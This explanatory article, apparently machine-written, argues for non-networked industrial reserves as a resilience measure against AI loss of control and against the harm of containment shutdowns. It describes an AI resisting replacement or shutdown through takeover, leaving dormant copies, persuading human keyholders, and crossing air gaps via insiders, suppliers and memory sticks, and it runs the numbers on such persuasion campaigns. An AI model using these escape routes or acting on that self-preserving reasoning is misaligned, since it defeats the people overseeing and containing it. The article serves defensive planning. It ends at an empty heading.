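# Non-networked industrial capacity as a reserve against AI takeover

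## What is a non-networked industrial reserve?

A non-networked industrial reserve is the equipment, supplies and trained people that a society keeps able to work without any connection to outside computer networks. It could include a generator that a crew can start by hand, a machine shop that takes no outside instructions, a radio station or a warehouse of antibiotics. Governments kept industrial reserves against war and shortage long before AI was a concern. A non-networked reserve would also give people machinery that an AI system could not reach if it escaped human control and gained access to much of the world's machinery through networks.

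Policy documents call this danger loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for cases where one or more general-purpose AI systems come to "operate outside of anyone's control" and people could regain control only at extreme cost, or not at all. A chatbot that threatens a user or an agent that deletes the wrong files would not qualify. Experts disagree widely about how likely such scenarios are. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at a level that would enable loss of control, though models have improved a good deal since.

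According to Bengio and colleagues, an AI system would need the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. They describe settings by criticality (how important the systems the AI touches are), access (the channels through which it can affect the world) and permissions (what people have authorised it to do). A reserve changes only the setting, bluntly removing access by disconnecting the plant.

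### Why networks matter

Access matters because computers now run so much physical equipment. Engineers call these computers and controllers operational technology (OT). The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, applies the term to programmable systems that detect or cause changes in the physical environment. Examples include industrial control, building automation and transport systems, and NIST states that all critical infrastructures contain OT. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security describes modern infrastructure as often highly interconnected and reliant on shared telecommunications networks, internet services and data flows.

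An AI without a body could therefore stop a pump or trip a power line if it could get commands to the right controller. It would not have to attack every plant, since a factory stops without electricity or deliveries. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that supply chains now depend so heavily on digital systems that an outage lasting days could cause severe shocks or collapse. No outage on that scale has happened yet, so the claim is untested.

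Recent tests suggest that AI models have much of the skill such attacks would take. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to piece together the steps of an attack. Three models produced successful plans in roughly 90% of attempts, while three others that the researchers also classed as frontier models did so in between 17.9% and 31.9%. Frenos did not name the models, which only planned the attacks and did not carry them out. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models in an isolated laboratory at the consultancy Booz Allen met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment. Starting from a breach at the network's edge, they reached an industrial control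 network in just over 16 minutes.

Both firms set the models these tasks, so the results are evidence of ability, not of whether an AI would attack of its own accord. Humans appear to be responsible for the attacks on real utilities. In the last week of July 2026, hackers targeted more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota alone, and utilities in at least a dozen states reported incidents to the FBI, according to Water Online's *Water Utilities Seek Resources To Combat Growing Cyberattack Threat*. Jones (2026) reported in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* that suspicion fell on groups with links to Iran. But the distinction between human and AI attacks is already becoming less clear. *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors* (Kovacs, 2026) covered a joint warning from US agencies about attacks on these industrial controllers.

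### A pumping station, step by step

A hypothetical pumping station, made of ordinary parts, fills a town's water tower. A sensor in the tower measures the water level. A programmable logic controller, which is a small rugged computer, reads the sensor and runs a short program that starts the pump when the level falls below two metres and stops it at four. The operator can see the level and change those two numbers on a screen in the pump house. A remote link carries the same readings to a control room across town and brings commands back. The company that installed the controller may also use the link for remote maintenance.

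The network connection is the obvious way for an attacker to get in. *Американские водоканалы успешно отбили атаку, просто вернувшись к технологиям прошлого века* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the attacks on American water utilities, describes a warning that the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency issued on 30 July. In some cases, intruders had changed the passwords and network addresses of internet-connected controllers, and operators could no longer monitor or control their own equipment.

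If the utility cuts the link, the tower still fills, because the sensor, controller and pump are all on site and the program needs nothing from outside. The control room can no longer monitor the tower, so somebody has to drive out and read the screen. *CI Fortify* defines isolation as this ability to disconnect a system when required and keep it working. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cybersecurity agency, wrote the 2026 guidance with foreign partners for operators of vital services. The Directorate warns that isolation will trigger manual processes and interrupt traffic between systems.

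Isolation is different from physical separation, which concerns how the utility built the network. A physically separate control system shares no switches, routers, computers or other active network equipment with less vital systems. If the pump controller and the office email run through the same switch, the station is not separate, and pulling one cable may leave another path open through somebody's laptop. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore treats separation as something a utility must have before it can isolate physically. Separation alone doesn't isolate a station, though. A station with its own dedicated fibre to the control room is separate from the office, but an intruder in the control room can still command the pump. An air gap is the absence of any network connection to the outside.

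A utility may also find that it cannot isolate its control systems when it tries. If a server at head office checks the operator's password, cutting the link locks the operator out of the pump-house screen. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance*, a notice from the US water sector's security clearing house, highlights similar hidden dependencies on name lookup, clock signals, shared computing hardware and backups. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends periodic tests that isolate all vital systems together, because testing one system alone can miss what it needs from the others.

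Now suppose the utility no longer trusts the controller's software. Cutting the network link doesn't change the program. If an intruder rewrote it last week, the isolated station will still run the intruder's version, and the screen might show three metres while the tower overflows. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wants operators to plan for this. Cybersecurity Dive quotes its advice to assume that in a conflict "threat actors will have some access to the OT network". The utility can reload the program from a clean copy, if it has one it trusts. Otherwise it can switch the controller off and have a worker read a gauge, start the pump at its own switch and turn the valves. CISA's advice treats this manual operation as a separate line of defence. According to the American Hospital Association's summary of the plan (AHA, 2026), operators should practise replacing systems or switching to manual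 ones in case isolation fails.

The water utility in Childersburg, Alabama, did much the same on 27 July. Antipov reports that after attackers targeted a controller, staff switched off the whole supervisory system (the software that monitors and commands equipment) and ran the waterworks by hand, with no effect on the water supply. They were still running it by hand two weeks later, while specialists improved the defences. In Woodbine, New Jersey, attackers broke the telephone connection to the water system, and staff restarted equipment manually and ran it for a time without automation. Elsewhere, the wider campaign led some utilities to tell customers to boil their water, as Lyngaas (2026) reported in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*. Childersburg and Woodbine are small towns and their disruptions were short, so they are weak evidence that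 a large city could run its water system by hand for several months.

The last change is to replace the controller with a float switch. A float rides on the water in the tower. When it rises far enough, it tips a switch that breaks the circuit to the pump; when it sinks, the switch closes and the pump starts again. This is analog control, meaning control by mechanical, hydraulic or simple electrical devices that run no software, so nobody can reprogram it from a distance. The utility loses a good deal, including the log of past levels, the early alarms and any easy way to coordinate this pump with the next one. Floats also stick, so a sensible engineer would add a hand valve that lets a worker shut off the flow. The valve is manual operation again because, unlike the float, it needs somebody there to turn it.

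| | Connection to other networks | Software | Staff at the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical separation | Possible, at known points that staff can cut | Usually present | No more than usual |
| Isolation | None to the outside while it lasts | Usually still running | More than usual |
| Analog control | Possible elsewhere in the plant | None in the control itself | For checks and repairs |
| Manual operation | Possible elsewhere in the plant | None needed to run the pump | Whenever the pump needs attention |

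A plant isolated from networks usually still runs on software, and that software may be getting less secure. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that isolated systems fall behind on security patches, and that staff who bring in data on memory sticks can also bring in malware.

An analog plant still depends on networked systems elsewhere. The pump with the float switch draws power from a grid full of OT. The town needs disinfectant from a firm that probably takes its orders online, and the next float switch will come from a factory that runs on computers. The Australian Signals Directorate expects utilities in a crisis to compete with one another for fuel, chemicals and outside technicians. A plant with no networks on site can still lose everything it needs within a week or two.

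### What a reserve consists of, and what it is for

A reserve therefore has to include more than old-fashioned machines. There is no settled classification, but four forms cover most of what people have in mind. The first is idle plant, which is equipment kept in storage, such as a diesel pump that nobody runs until an emergency. The second is working plant that can disconnect, such as the pumping station itself, which runs every day and can cut its links on order. The third is stockpiles of supplies such as fuel, disinfectant and spare floats, and the fourth is trained people who know which valve to turn. Each is close to useless without some of the others, as the diesel pump needs both diesel and somebody who has started it before.

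How much of each a society would want depends on the purpose. The most obvious purpose is to survive an attack by keeping water, power and medicine going while a hostile system is still active. This depends heavily on when utilities disconnect. If the 16 minutes in Booz Allen's laboratory are any guide, a utility that has to hold a meeting before disconnecting may act too late.

A reserve could also help people survive the shutdowns that governments might use to stop an AI. Gruetzemacher lists what an advanced AI system would depend on at global scale: data centres, networks, robots, production and electricity. Containment measures cut those dependencies. In the most severe class of measures, authorities shut down power and production, and the disruption to medicine, food and water probably affects billions of people. Even an air-gapped pumping station would stop when the grid did, unless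 it had its own generator and fuel. A reserve factory would also need the authorities' permission to keep running during a production shutdown, which presumably means convincing them that the AI could not use it. According to Gruetzemacher, preparing for shutdowns also makes leaders more likely to order one when they need to, because they expect the harm to be survivable.

The reserve's last purpose is rebuilding. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained AI might leave dormant copies of itself on ordinary devices and restart as the networks come back. The safest responses would be to leave some of the containment in place indefinitely or to replace the network and computing equipment outright. Either could continue long after any stockpile ran out, so a reserve for rebuilding needs machinery that can make things, especially spare parts, and people who can teach others to use it.

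Few people have proposed any of this with AI in mind. Gruetzemacher reports that the most relevant work on managing loss-of-control incidents of any kind appeared only within the preceding year. The paper lists food, pharmaceutical supply chains and electricity as priorities, but leaves the detail on medicines and energy to future work. Food has the most research behind it, but Gruetzemacher finds that no state has acted on the results. The official isolation guidance is far more practical, and Cybersecurity Dive quotes CISA telling operators to prepare for isolated running "for weeks to months". That guidance was written with hostile states and criminals in mind, however, and applies only partly to AI. Unlike a foreign government's hackers, an AI system might need the town's electricity to continue existing, which gives the town's own government a reason to cut the power.

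## Who has proposed such reserves, and in which AI scenarios would they help?

The fullest published argument for a reserve, by Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, starts from the problem that a government cutting a town's power to stop an AI would also cut off the town's residents. Gruetzemacher calls for backup supplies but does not say that they must be off the network. That is a short inference, since the shutdowns would also take down the networks.

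### Gruetzemacher's framework

Gruetzemacher separates adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control, from accidental loss of control, in which none does. In the accidental case, automated systems might compete for electricity or money faster than anybody could intervene, or a society might rely on AI for so long that it forgot how to manage without it. An adversary adapts, so the response has to escalate, and each measure stays in force until people verify that it worked. An accidental spiral should stop once people separate the systems that drive it. For accidental loss of control, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers that trip automatically and reset quickly, like the trading halts on a stock exchange.

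Both kinds of response come in three classes, ranked by how much ordinary infrastructure they take away.

| | Against an AI that resists | Against an accidental spiral | What the public loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints | At most the services of one data centre |
| Class 1 | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks | Networks, cloud services, robots |
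| Class 2 | Shutdown of power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Potentially electricity, and with it food, water and medical care |

Under this scheme, leaders should turn to a class of measure roughly when the incident does as much damage as the measure would. A reserve lowers the measure's damage, so it could change when leaders act.

Gruetzemacher wants two kinds of resilience. The first keeps an incident reversible. For example, robots could carry hardware that stops them unless a human-controlled system regularly renews their permission to run, and power stations could have a physical off switch that no software can override. This draws on work by RAND researchers who argue that some safeguards could hold even against a superintelligence. The second is resilience to the containment measures themselves, and most of a non-networked reserve would serve this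 second purpose.

### Making a shutdown survivable

The case for this second kind of resilience runs roughly as follows.

1. Some AI systems will stop only if people cut networks, computing or power.
2. In an unprepared society, the severest of those cuts would kill a great many people.
3. Leaders who expect those deaths will refuse to give the order, or will give it too late.
4. Backup food, medicine and power would bring the deaths down to a level that leaders could accept.
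5. Leaders with a reserve would therefore give the order when they had to.
6. An AI that knew this would see less chance of success, and would be less likely to try.

Gruetzemacher gives no numbers, but a simple calculation can illustrate how a reserve might affect the decision to order a shutdown. Suppose a takeover would kill *L* people, a shutdown would kill *D*, and the shutdown would have a probability *s* of stopping the takeover. A leader who only counted lives would order the shutdown if the probability of a takeover exceeded *D* / (*s* × *L*). With invented figures of 8 billion deaths from a takeover, 400 million from a shutdown and a 50% chance that the shutdown works, the threshold is 10%. If a reserve cut deaths from the shutdown to 40 million, the threshold would fall to 1%.

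This apparently large gain depends heavily on whether shutdowns work. If the chance of success were one in twenty, the leader without a reserve would need to be certain of a takeover, and the threshold for the leader with one would be back at 10%. A leader who acted at the 1% threshold would kill 40 million people, usually over a false alarm. No elected government is likely to do that, and Gruetzemacher wants extremely high confidence before anybody orders a Class 2 shutdown. A reserve removes one reason to refuse a shutdown but doesn't help establish whether the threat is real.

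To save 360 million people, as in the example, the reserve would also have to include a food and medicine programme far larger than a few protected workshops. Gruetzemacher doubts that existing government plans could handle a nationwide crisis, because of the record of American schemes to keep the government itself running after a disaster.

### How much harm would a reserve have to absorb?

Whether such reserves would help depends on what leaders shut down. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the policy research institute RAND, examines some of the most drastic measures, including a worldwide internet shutdown and nuclear explosions in space.

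An internet shutdown would disrupt the control of infrastructure, finance, public safety, traffic and the armed forces. Vermeer expects massive economic harm and significant harm to people's well-being if there is no preparation. If governments took down the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, but a capable AI might use the numerical addresses directly. In that case, a reserve would have to support people through an outage that barely slowed the AI down.

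The nuclear option is worse. The explosions would send an electromagnetic pulse to the ground, inducing damaging voltages in electronics. Long wires pick up more of the pulse, so the electricity grid is badly exposed, while the walls of a large data centre may shield the computers inside. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take 50 to 100 detonations. To survive this, a reserve would need generators whose electronics could withstand a pulse, since disconnecting a generator from the internet does not protect it from one.

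According to Vermeer, a pulse makes sense only if it harms the AI's plans more than it harms people's efforts to survive and fight back. A reserve would improve that balance. But Vermeer doubts that any of the measures would work reliably, which weakens the first step of Gruetzemacher's argument. Gruetzemacher replies that a network shutdown can be disruptive without being complete, though copies of the AI would probably keep spreading somewhere. Vermeer also thinks that advance planning could allow coordinated local and national responses with less collateral damage. If so, planners might do better to prepare for regional cuts lasting weeks before preparing for a total worldwide loss.

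### What officials asked for in a simulated crisis

Some evidence on whether leaders would hesitate comes from four exercises that RAND ran over two months from spring 2025 (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). Participants played the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Adviser. Each two-hour run used the same scenario with different people.

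The four groups had 50 places. Current or former government principals (the most senior officials) filled seven, other current or former government staff filled ten, and analysts from RAND and other organisations filled the remaining 33. The mix varied widely between groups. The third had eleven analysts and one government staff member, while the fourth had no analysts.

In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks hit other countries, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through digital systems worldwide, and had begun taking over factories. Nobody knew the agents' goals.

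Participants in all four runs asked for backup systems for critical infrastructure, such as finance, food and health care. They expected the agents to have compromised the existing systems so badly that recovery might be difficult. Trusted communications came up in only one run, where participants pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications. The evidence for manual backups is weaker still, because the RAND analysts inferred that they might be needed. They based this on participants in every run asking how to switch off the riskiest machines without switching off everything.

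"Backup" is also ambiguous. When Smith and colleagues write of resetting infrastructure to backups, they could equally mean clean copies of software or a second waterworks. It would be an overstatement to say that four groups of officials and analysts asked for non-networked industry.

The exercises lend some support to the idea that leaders would worry about the damage a shutdown would do. Participants expected their emergency measures to have serious side effects and wanted estimates of them. But in the second turn, their ideas for a counterattack went as far as electromagnetic pulse weapons. No run gave participants a working reserve, so we can't tell whether one would have changed their decisions. RAND has said that later runs may include a version of the scenario with better-protected infrastructure. That would come closer to testing this, although a game can't show whether the measures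 officials want would work.

Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether China, terrorists or an AI had launched the attack, so they looked for measures they would not regret whoever was to blame, such as stronger cyberdefences and the isolation of suspect data centres. A water supply that works without a network would seem to qualify too, so this finding also supports the case for a reserve.

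### Would a reserve deter an AI?

Gruetzemacher's last step, that a credible threat of shutdown would lead an AI to decide against a takeover, is much harder to defend. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence needs an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh consequences and change its behaviour to avoid punishment. The paper adds that an uncontrolled AI is unlikely to share those incentives, and that even military force may become ineffective once the AI has secured its own computing power and energy.

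This is a good objection to threats of punishment, but a reserve would deter by making a takeover less likely to succeed. That could work even if the AI feared nothing, because a system pursuing almost any goal has some reason to avoid plans that fail. The AI would still have to know about the reserve, expect leaders to use it and have something to gain by waiting.

The last condition is the most doubtful. Gruetzemacher concedes that AI systems that expect their developers to replace them soon may take significant risks. A model that will be replaced next month may never have a better option than a takeover plan with a 5% chance of success.

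Building a reserve could lead an AI to attempt a takeover sooner. The work would take years, and an AI that followed its progress could conclude that its chances were getting worse and act before the reserve was finished. An AI that moves early may be less capable and easier to stop, but people would have only a partly stocked reserve to fall back on.

The AI might also attack the reserve first. A reserve can deter only attackers who know about it, but publishing its locations would help them target it. A government could announce how much it had stored and hide the locations, but delivery records and payrolls that could reveal them would probably be on ordinary networked computers. Many small sites would be safer than a few big ones. An AI without robots would also have to recruit people to sabotage an isolated plant, and one of them might report the plot.

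Deterrence has firmer foundations between countries than against an AI bent on taking over, because governments have long experience of what other governments want and fear but no such experience with such an AI. Inspired by the Cold War, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose resilience as a way for the United States to deter AI-fuelled conflict with other states.

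The rest of Gruetzemacher's argument does not depend on deterring an AI. Making a shutdown survivable would be useful even if the prospect of one never changed an AI's plans. It would also be useful after an accidental loss of control, where there is no adversary to deter. Circuit breakers trip without a leader's approval, so a reserve would not make them more likely to trip, but it would reduce the harm when they did.

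### Proposals for analog and independent backups

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, come closer to asking for the actual equipment. They expect states to build autonomous software agents that attack electricity, fuel and water supplies, and they fear that a state could lose control of one. An escaped armed robot would eventually run out of fuel, ammunition or spare parts, but software doesn't have these limits. It can copy itself from computer to computer, and defenders may never be sure that they have found every copy.

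Dubber and Lazar therefore want water and energy systems that can fall back to local control by human operators. They also want governments and operators to pay for paper or other non-digital copies of critical records, manual signalling systems, and recovery procedures that work without a network. They say they do not want a full return to manual operation. Much of this is old cybersecurity advice, as they acknowledge. Operators have often put it off because of cost or misplaced confidence in their digital defences. When they wrote, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind.

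More recently, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) recommended preparing independent backups, alternative communications and replacement capacity before a crisis. Their paper, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, analyzes how safeguards could fail on the way to a catastrophe. More usefully, they warn that several safeguards can fail together if they rely on the same infrastructure, and that a recovery plan may depend on the systems it is supposed to replace. The analysis is conceptual and does not estimate how much a backup would reduce the risk.

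Others have approached the subject through law and civil defence. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), existing rules on emergency operations and recovery do not require operators to be able to deliver a service without AI. The article proposes that AI-controlled machinery have a clearly marked manual control that anyone present could use to stop it safely. It also recommends that institutions keep offline copies of essential records and test whether they can restore them. An essay in Small Wars Journal (2026) calls for stronger American civil defence against AI-enabled cyberattacks, engineered pandemics and drone strikes on infrastructure. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy.

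### Four scenarios compared

How useful a reserve would be depends on the kind of AI failure. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a middle range of "bounded" cases, which do great damage and are difficult but not impossible to contain. A reserve makes most sense in these cases, because smaller incidents hardly call for one and it may not survive the worst ones.

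A reserve would probably do the most good if AI agents were in the networks but had no robots. The AI could reach whatever was online but would need human help to touch anything else. A waterworks that crews can run by hand would keep supplying the town, and its operators would have time to find and clean the infected machines. The AI would also lose some of its power to blackmail the town by threatening to cut off the water. Electricity would matter most. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that many other sectors would struggle to function without it unless they had long-term backup generation.

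Whether an AI would cut the power depends partly on its aims. An AI that aims to keep running has a reason to leave the power on, at least where its own computers are, but the military agents that worry Dubber and Lazar might have been built to shut power off.

In **a deliberate shutdown by governments**, the threat to the pumping station comes from human leaders. Because they can choose when to act, operators might have some hours to disconnect and fill their tanks, but the outage could cover whole countries instead of a few towns. Gruetzemacher notes that cold countries could be especially vulnerable to a loss of natural gas in the middle of winter. A reserve could keep hospitals, water and food supplies going at a basic level. It could also give leaders time to check that they had dealt with the AI before restoring the networks, which might reactivate a dormant copy.

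A national reserve protects only the nation that has it. According to Vermeer, nine of the twelve organisations that operate the domain name system's root servers have their headquarters in the United States. An American government with a reserve might find it easier to order a shutdown that would mainly harm countries without one. Gruetzemacher accepts that no single country could manage a widely distributed AI without either cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty, and calls the framework's failure to discuss international coordination a serious limitation.

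**Slow dependence on AI.** In this case the utility hands over one decision after another, without any attack, until nobody on the staff can run the pumps without AI. The same thing happens at banks, hospitals and ministries. Stockpiles of fuel and antibiotics would help little, because there may never be a moment when anyone declares an emergency and opens them. People who can still do the work, and the equipment they need, would help more, because they make it practical to switch off an AI system when the public or the government no longer wants it.

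Sienicki and Sienicki recommend retained expertise, independent infrastructure and decisions that people can still contest. They observe that an organisation may keep the authority to shut down an AI but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. A reserve can provide one only if people keep using it. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which is about how firms should prepare for the loss of AI services, calls a fallback "fictional" if the firm has closed the manual process or let it wither. A reserve could slowly decline in the same way. A government that relies on AI for everything else will also be tempted to let AI manage the reserve.

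**A takeover with robots or new weapons.** Disconnection protects a plant from commands sent over a network, but not from a robot that enters and breaks the float switch. An AI with enough robots could also run power stations and factories for itself, so a shutdown might hurt people far more than it hurt the AI. If the AI used an engineered pathogen, the disease could kill the crew even though the diesel pump still worked. Stored antibiotics would not help against a virus, or against bacteria designed to resist them.

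A reserve may help in this scenario only early on, before the AI controls production. Robots need electricity, spare parts and repairs, and while people still control the factories that supply them, a reserve would make closing those factories less harmful. Measures from Gruetzemacher's other kind of resilience have a better chance of preventing this scenario. They include hardware that stops robots from operating without human authorisation and closer monitoring of equipment that could make biological weapons.

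## Can disconnection keep out a highly capable AI?

Cutting a pumping station's network link blocks any command that would arrive over it. An AI could still reach the station through a contractor's compromised laptop, a shipment of compromised controllers, or an operator persuaded to help. Disconnection therefore protects against a highly capable AI only to the extent that these routes work less well for it than a network.

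### Limits that bind any intelligence

A superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, would still have to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* (2025), RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose that defenders base safeguards on those limits. They offer this as a hypothesis for engineers to test and do not claim that a perfect defence is possible.

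The limits of computation are the easiest to quantify. A strong encryption key has 256 bits, which allows about 10^77 different keys. A computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need more than 10^51 years to try them all. Greater intelligence doesn't shorten that search, but a highly capable AI might find a way to avoid it, and nobody has proved that no such shortcut exists.

Information theory limits what anyone can learn from a signal. If the plan of a pumping station exists only on paper in a locked cabinet, an AI can guess at it from similar stations, but it can't deduce which valve the crew replaced last spring. Acting at a distance also has physical requirements, since a command needs a wire, a radio wave, a memory stick or a person to carry it, and turning a valve takes force at the valve. An air gap relies on these requirements, so greater intelligence alone will not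 get a command across it.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater want to treat superintelligence as an ordinary, if extreme, problem in security engineering. Security engineers start from primitives, basic building blocks such as the fact that a command needs a carrier. Protocols set out how to use these primitives. At the pumping station, a protocol might require two signatures before a memory stick enters the building. Practices keep the protocol workable for a tired crew on a night shift, and a threat model specifies what the attacker can do.

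### Alice, Bob and AIvan

Vermeer and Heitzenrater imagine Alice sending Bob a secret message while an AI called AIvan tries to intercept it. They repeatedly raise AIvan's assumed abilities, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, and the defenders add more layers of protection in response.

Alice and Bob first move their encryption key offline, because an AI that can break into their computers could read a key stored there. But electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals that can reveal what it is doing, so they add Faraday shielding, a conducting enclosure that blocks such signals.

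AIvan might then attack the encryption. Large quantum computers could break some widely used kinds, so Alice and Bob switch to post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to resist them. These could still fail if someone found a shortcut for breaking them. As a final layer, Alice and Bob use a one-time pad, a truly random key that is as long as the message and never reused. Every possible message of that length fits the intercepted text equally well, so even unlimited computing power can't pick out the right one.

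AIvan could still steal the pad or persuade Bob to hand it over. But Vermeer and Heitzenrater think each layer forces the attacker to use more time, computing power or energy and makes detection more likely, which gives people a chance to respond.

The example is about keeping a secret, whereas a pumping station has to keep working. AIvan can't read a message encrypted with a one-time pad, but cutting the line would still stop the message from arriving. The station's layers might be a cut network link, then a float switch to replace a controller the crew no longer trusts, then a rule that two people must be present at the pump in case an AI has persuaded one of them. The station has no final layer as strong as the one-time pad, because a mathematical proof can't prevent someone from smashing the pump.

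### What the critics say

Critics of the RAND hypothesis point out that people of ordinary intelligence have already defeated many of these safeguards, so a superintelligence should be able to do at least as much. Attackers have crossed air gaps and got around encryption by tricking someone who held the key. Shielding is little use once a person inside agrees to help.

The critics also doubt that defenders would have enough time. Engineers would need to reassess their safeguards repeatedly, perhaps over years, while AI might improve in months. Alice and Bob add each layer as AIvan's abilities grow, but real defenders might not learn of a new ability until it has done damage.

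Governments would also have to protect a lot of equipment. An AI might kill 1% of the world's population to frighten everyone else into submission. To rule that out, governments would have to secure weapons, water, food, nuclear power stations and a growing number of self-driving cars. They would also need the will to do so, and many decision-makers are not yet convinced that the danger is real.

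The best reply from the RAND side is that the known failures were failures of particular people and sites. An attacker still needs an object, signal or person to carry a command across an air gap, and each of these can fail or leave traces. The objection about scale is also weaker against a reserve than against a plan to protect the whole world, because a reserve doesn't have to prevent every attack as long as enough of its sites survive.

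The critics can answer that an attacker could persuade Bob to help it instead of trying to defeat the laws of physics. The one-time pad is mathematically secure, but no known law limits how persuasive an AI can be. This is the hardest objection for the RAND side to answer, because so much of the defence depends on what people will do under pressure.

There is little direct evidence on whether disconnection can keep out a highly capable AI. In the "AI box" experiments, begun more than a decade ago, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined superintelligence and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into letting it out. He often succeeded, though some gatekeepers refused. A superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive than Yudkowsky, but a gatekeeper in a game has much less to lose by giving in than a real one would.

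Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that persuasion is never certain to work and that each attempt risks exposure, so defenders should require several people to approve anything dangerous. The critics consider this the stronger part of the RAND case. They also see a large advantage in defences placed where an AI would do harm, because these, if they worked, would stop an AI whether it came from a careless company, a hostile state or somebody who had downloaded a model.

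### How isolation fails

People carry memory sticks and laptops into isolated plants because the plants need data, updates and repairs. Suppliers are another way in, because somebody may tamper with a component before it arrives. Maintenance staff have a good reason to open cabinets and connect equipment. Insiders may give way to persuasion, bribes or threats, and an attacker with enough force can seize the building. Over the years, somebody may also reconnect the plant by accident.

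A reserve can close some of these routes. A float switch, for example, has no port for a memory stick. An AI can't have sabotaged spare parts that a utility bought and locked away before that AI existed, although someone else could have. Isolation from networks doesn't prevent physical seizure, which has to be addressed with locks, guards and distance.

Stuxnet, a malicious program, is the best-known case of an attack across an air gap. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, after it had attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The machines that controlled the plant's centrifuges had no internet connection, and the program is generally thought to have entered on removable media. It changed the centrifuges' speed, damaging many of them, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel.

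Stuxnet is good evidence that an air gap can fail to protect equipment controlled by software. But the attackers needed years of preparation and detailed knowledge of one plant, and Iran later replaced the damaged machines and continued enriching uranium. AI could make the planning and programming much easier, but it's less clear that AI would help get a memory stick through a guarded door. A program like Stuxnet would also have nothing to run on in a plant with purely analog control.

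### The arithmetic of shared custody

Suppose four people must all agree before anyone can connect a reserve site to a network, and an AI has a 0.3 probability of persuading each of them. If their decisions are independent, the probability that it persuades all four is 0.3^4 = 0.0081, or about 0.8%.

The four might not be independent, however. They may have the same employer, read the same false news or receive the same forged order. With a 5% chance of a common cause that sways all four, the total becomes:

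0.05 + (0.95 × 0.0081) ≈ 0.058, or about 5.8%

Most of the risk now comes from the common cause, and a fifth keyholder would reduce the total only to about 5.2%. It would be better to give each of the four existing keyholders a separate way to check whether an order is genuine.

An AI could also try many sites. With 100 sites and no common cause, the chance that at least one fails is:

1 − (1 − 0.0081)^100 ≈ 0.56, or about 56%

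Whether that matters depends on what the AI gains from one site. If each site only pumps water for its own town, the expected loss is less than one site in 100, and nearly all the towns still have water. But if each site holds the same radio codes or a list of all the other sites, losing one could expose the whole reserve, and adding sites would make the reserve weaker. A sensible reserve would therefore give each site only the secrets it needs.

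Adding more sites doesn't protect against a single cause that affects the whole country. If there is a 5% chance that one forged national order convinces every keyholder, there is a 5% chance of losing all the sites, whether there are ten or a thousand. Using different suppliers, local commanders and separate procedures would reduce this risk, but training would cost more and fewer parts would be interchangeable.

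Detection can change these results substantially. Suppose the AI approaches the sites one at a time and gives up on a site at the first refusal. Suppose also that half of the refusals lead to a report, and that one report alerts every site and ends the campaign. At each site, the AI has a 0.8% chance of success and about a 49.6% chance of exposure. Its chance of ever capturing a site before somebody reports it is 0.0081 / (0.0081 + 0.496), or about 1.6%.

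That is much lower than 56%, and it supports what Vermeer and Heitzenrater say about detection. But an AI can hold many conversations at once. If it approached all 100 sites on the same afternoon, its chance of capturing at least one would return to 56%, although the government would also receive about 50 reports.

Shared custody also makes the site harder to start in an emergency. If the same four people must be present to start it, and each has a 90% chance of getting there, all four will arrive only about 66% of the time. A shared-secret scheme, which splits a key so that a set number of holders can reconstruct it, could let any four of six people start the site, raising the chance of having enough people to about 98%. But if the same rule governed reconnection, the chance that the AI could persuade enough of them would rise from 0.8% to 7%. The reserve could use a looser rule for starting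 the pumps than for connecting them to a network.

The probabilities in these examples are invented, and nobody knows the right ones for a highly capable AI. If it had an independent 90% chance of persuading each of four keyholders, it would persuade all four about 66% of the time.

### How well AI can hack in 2026

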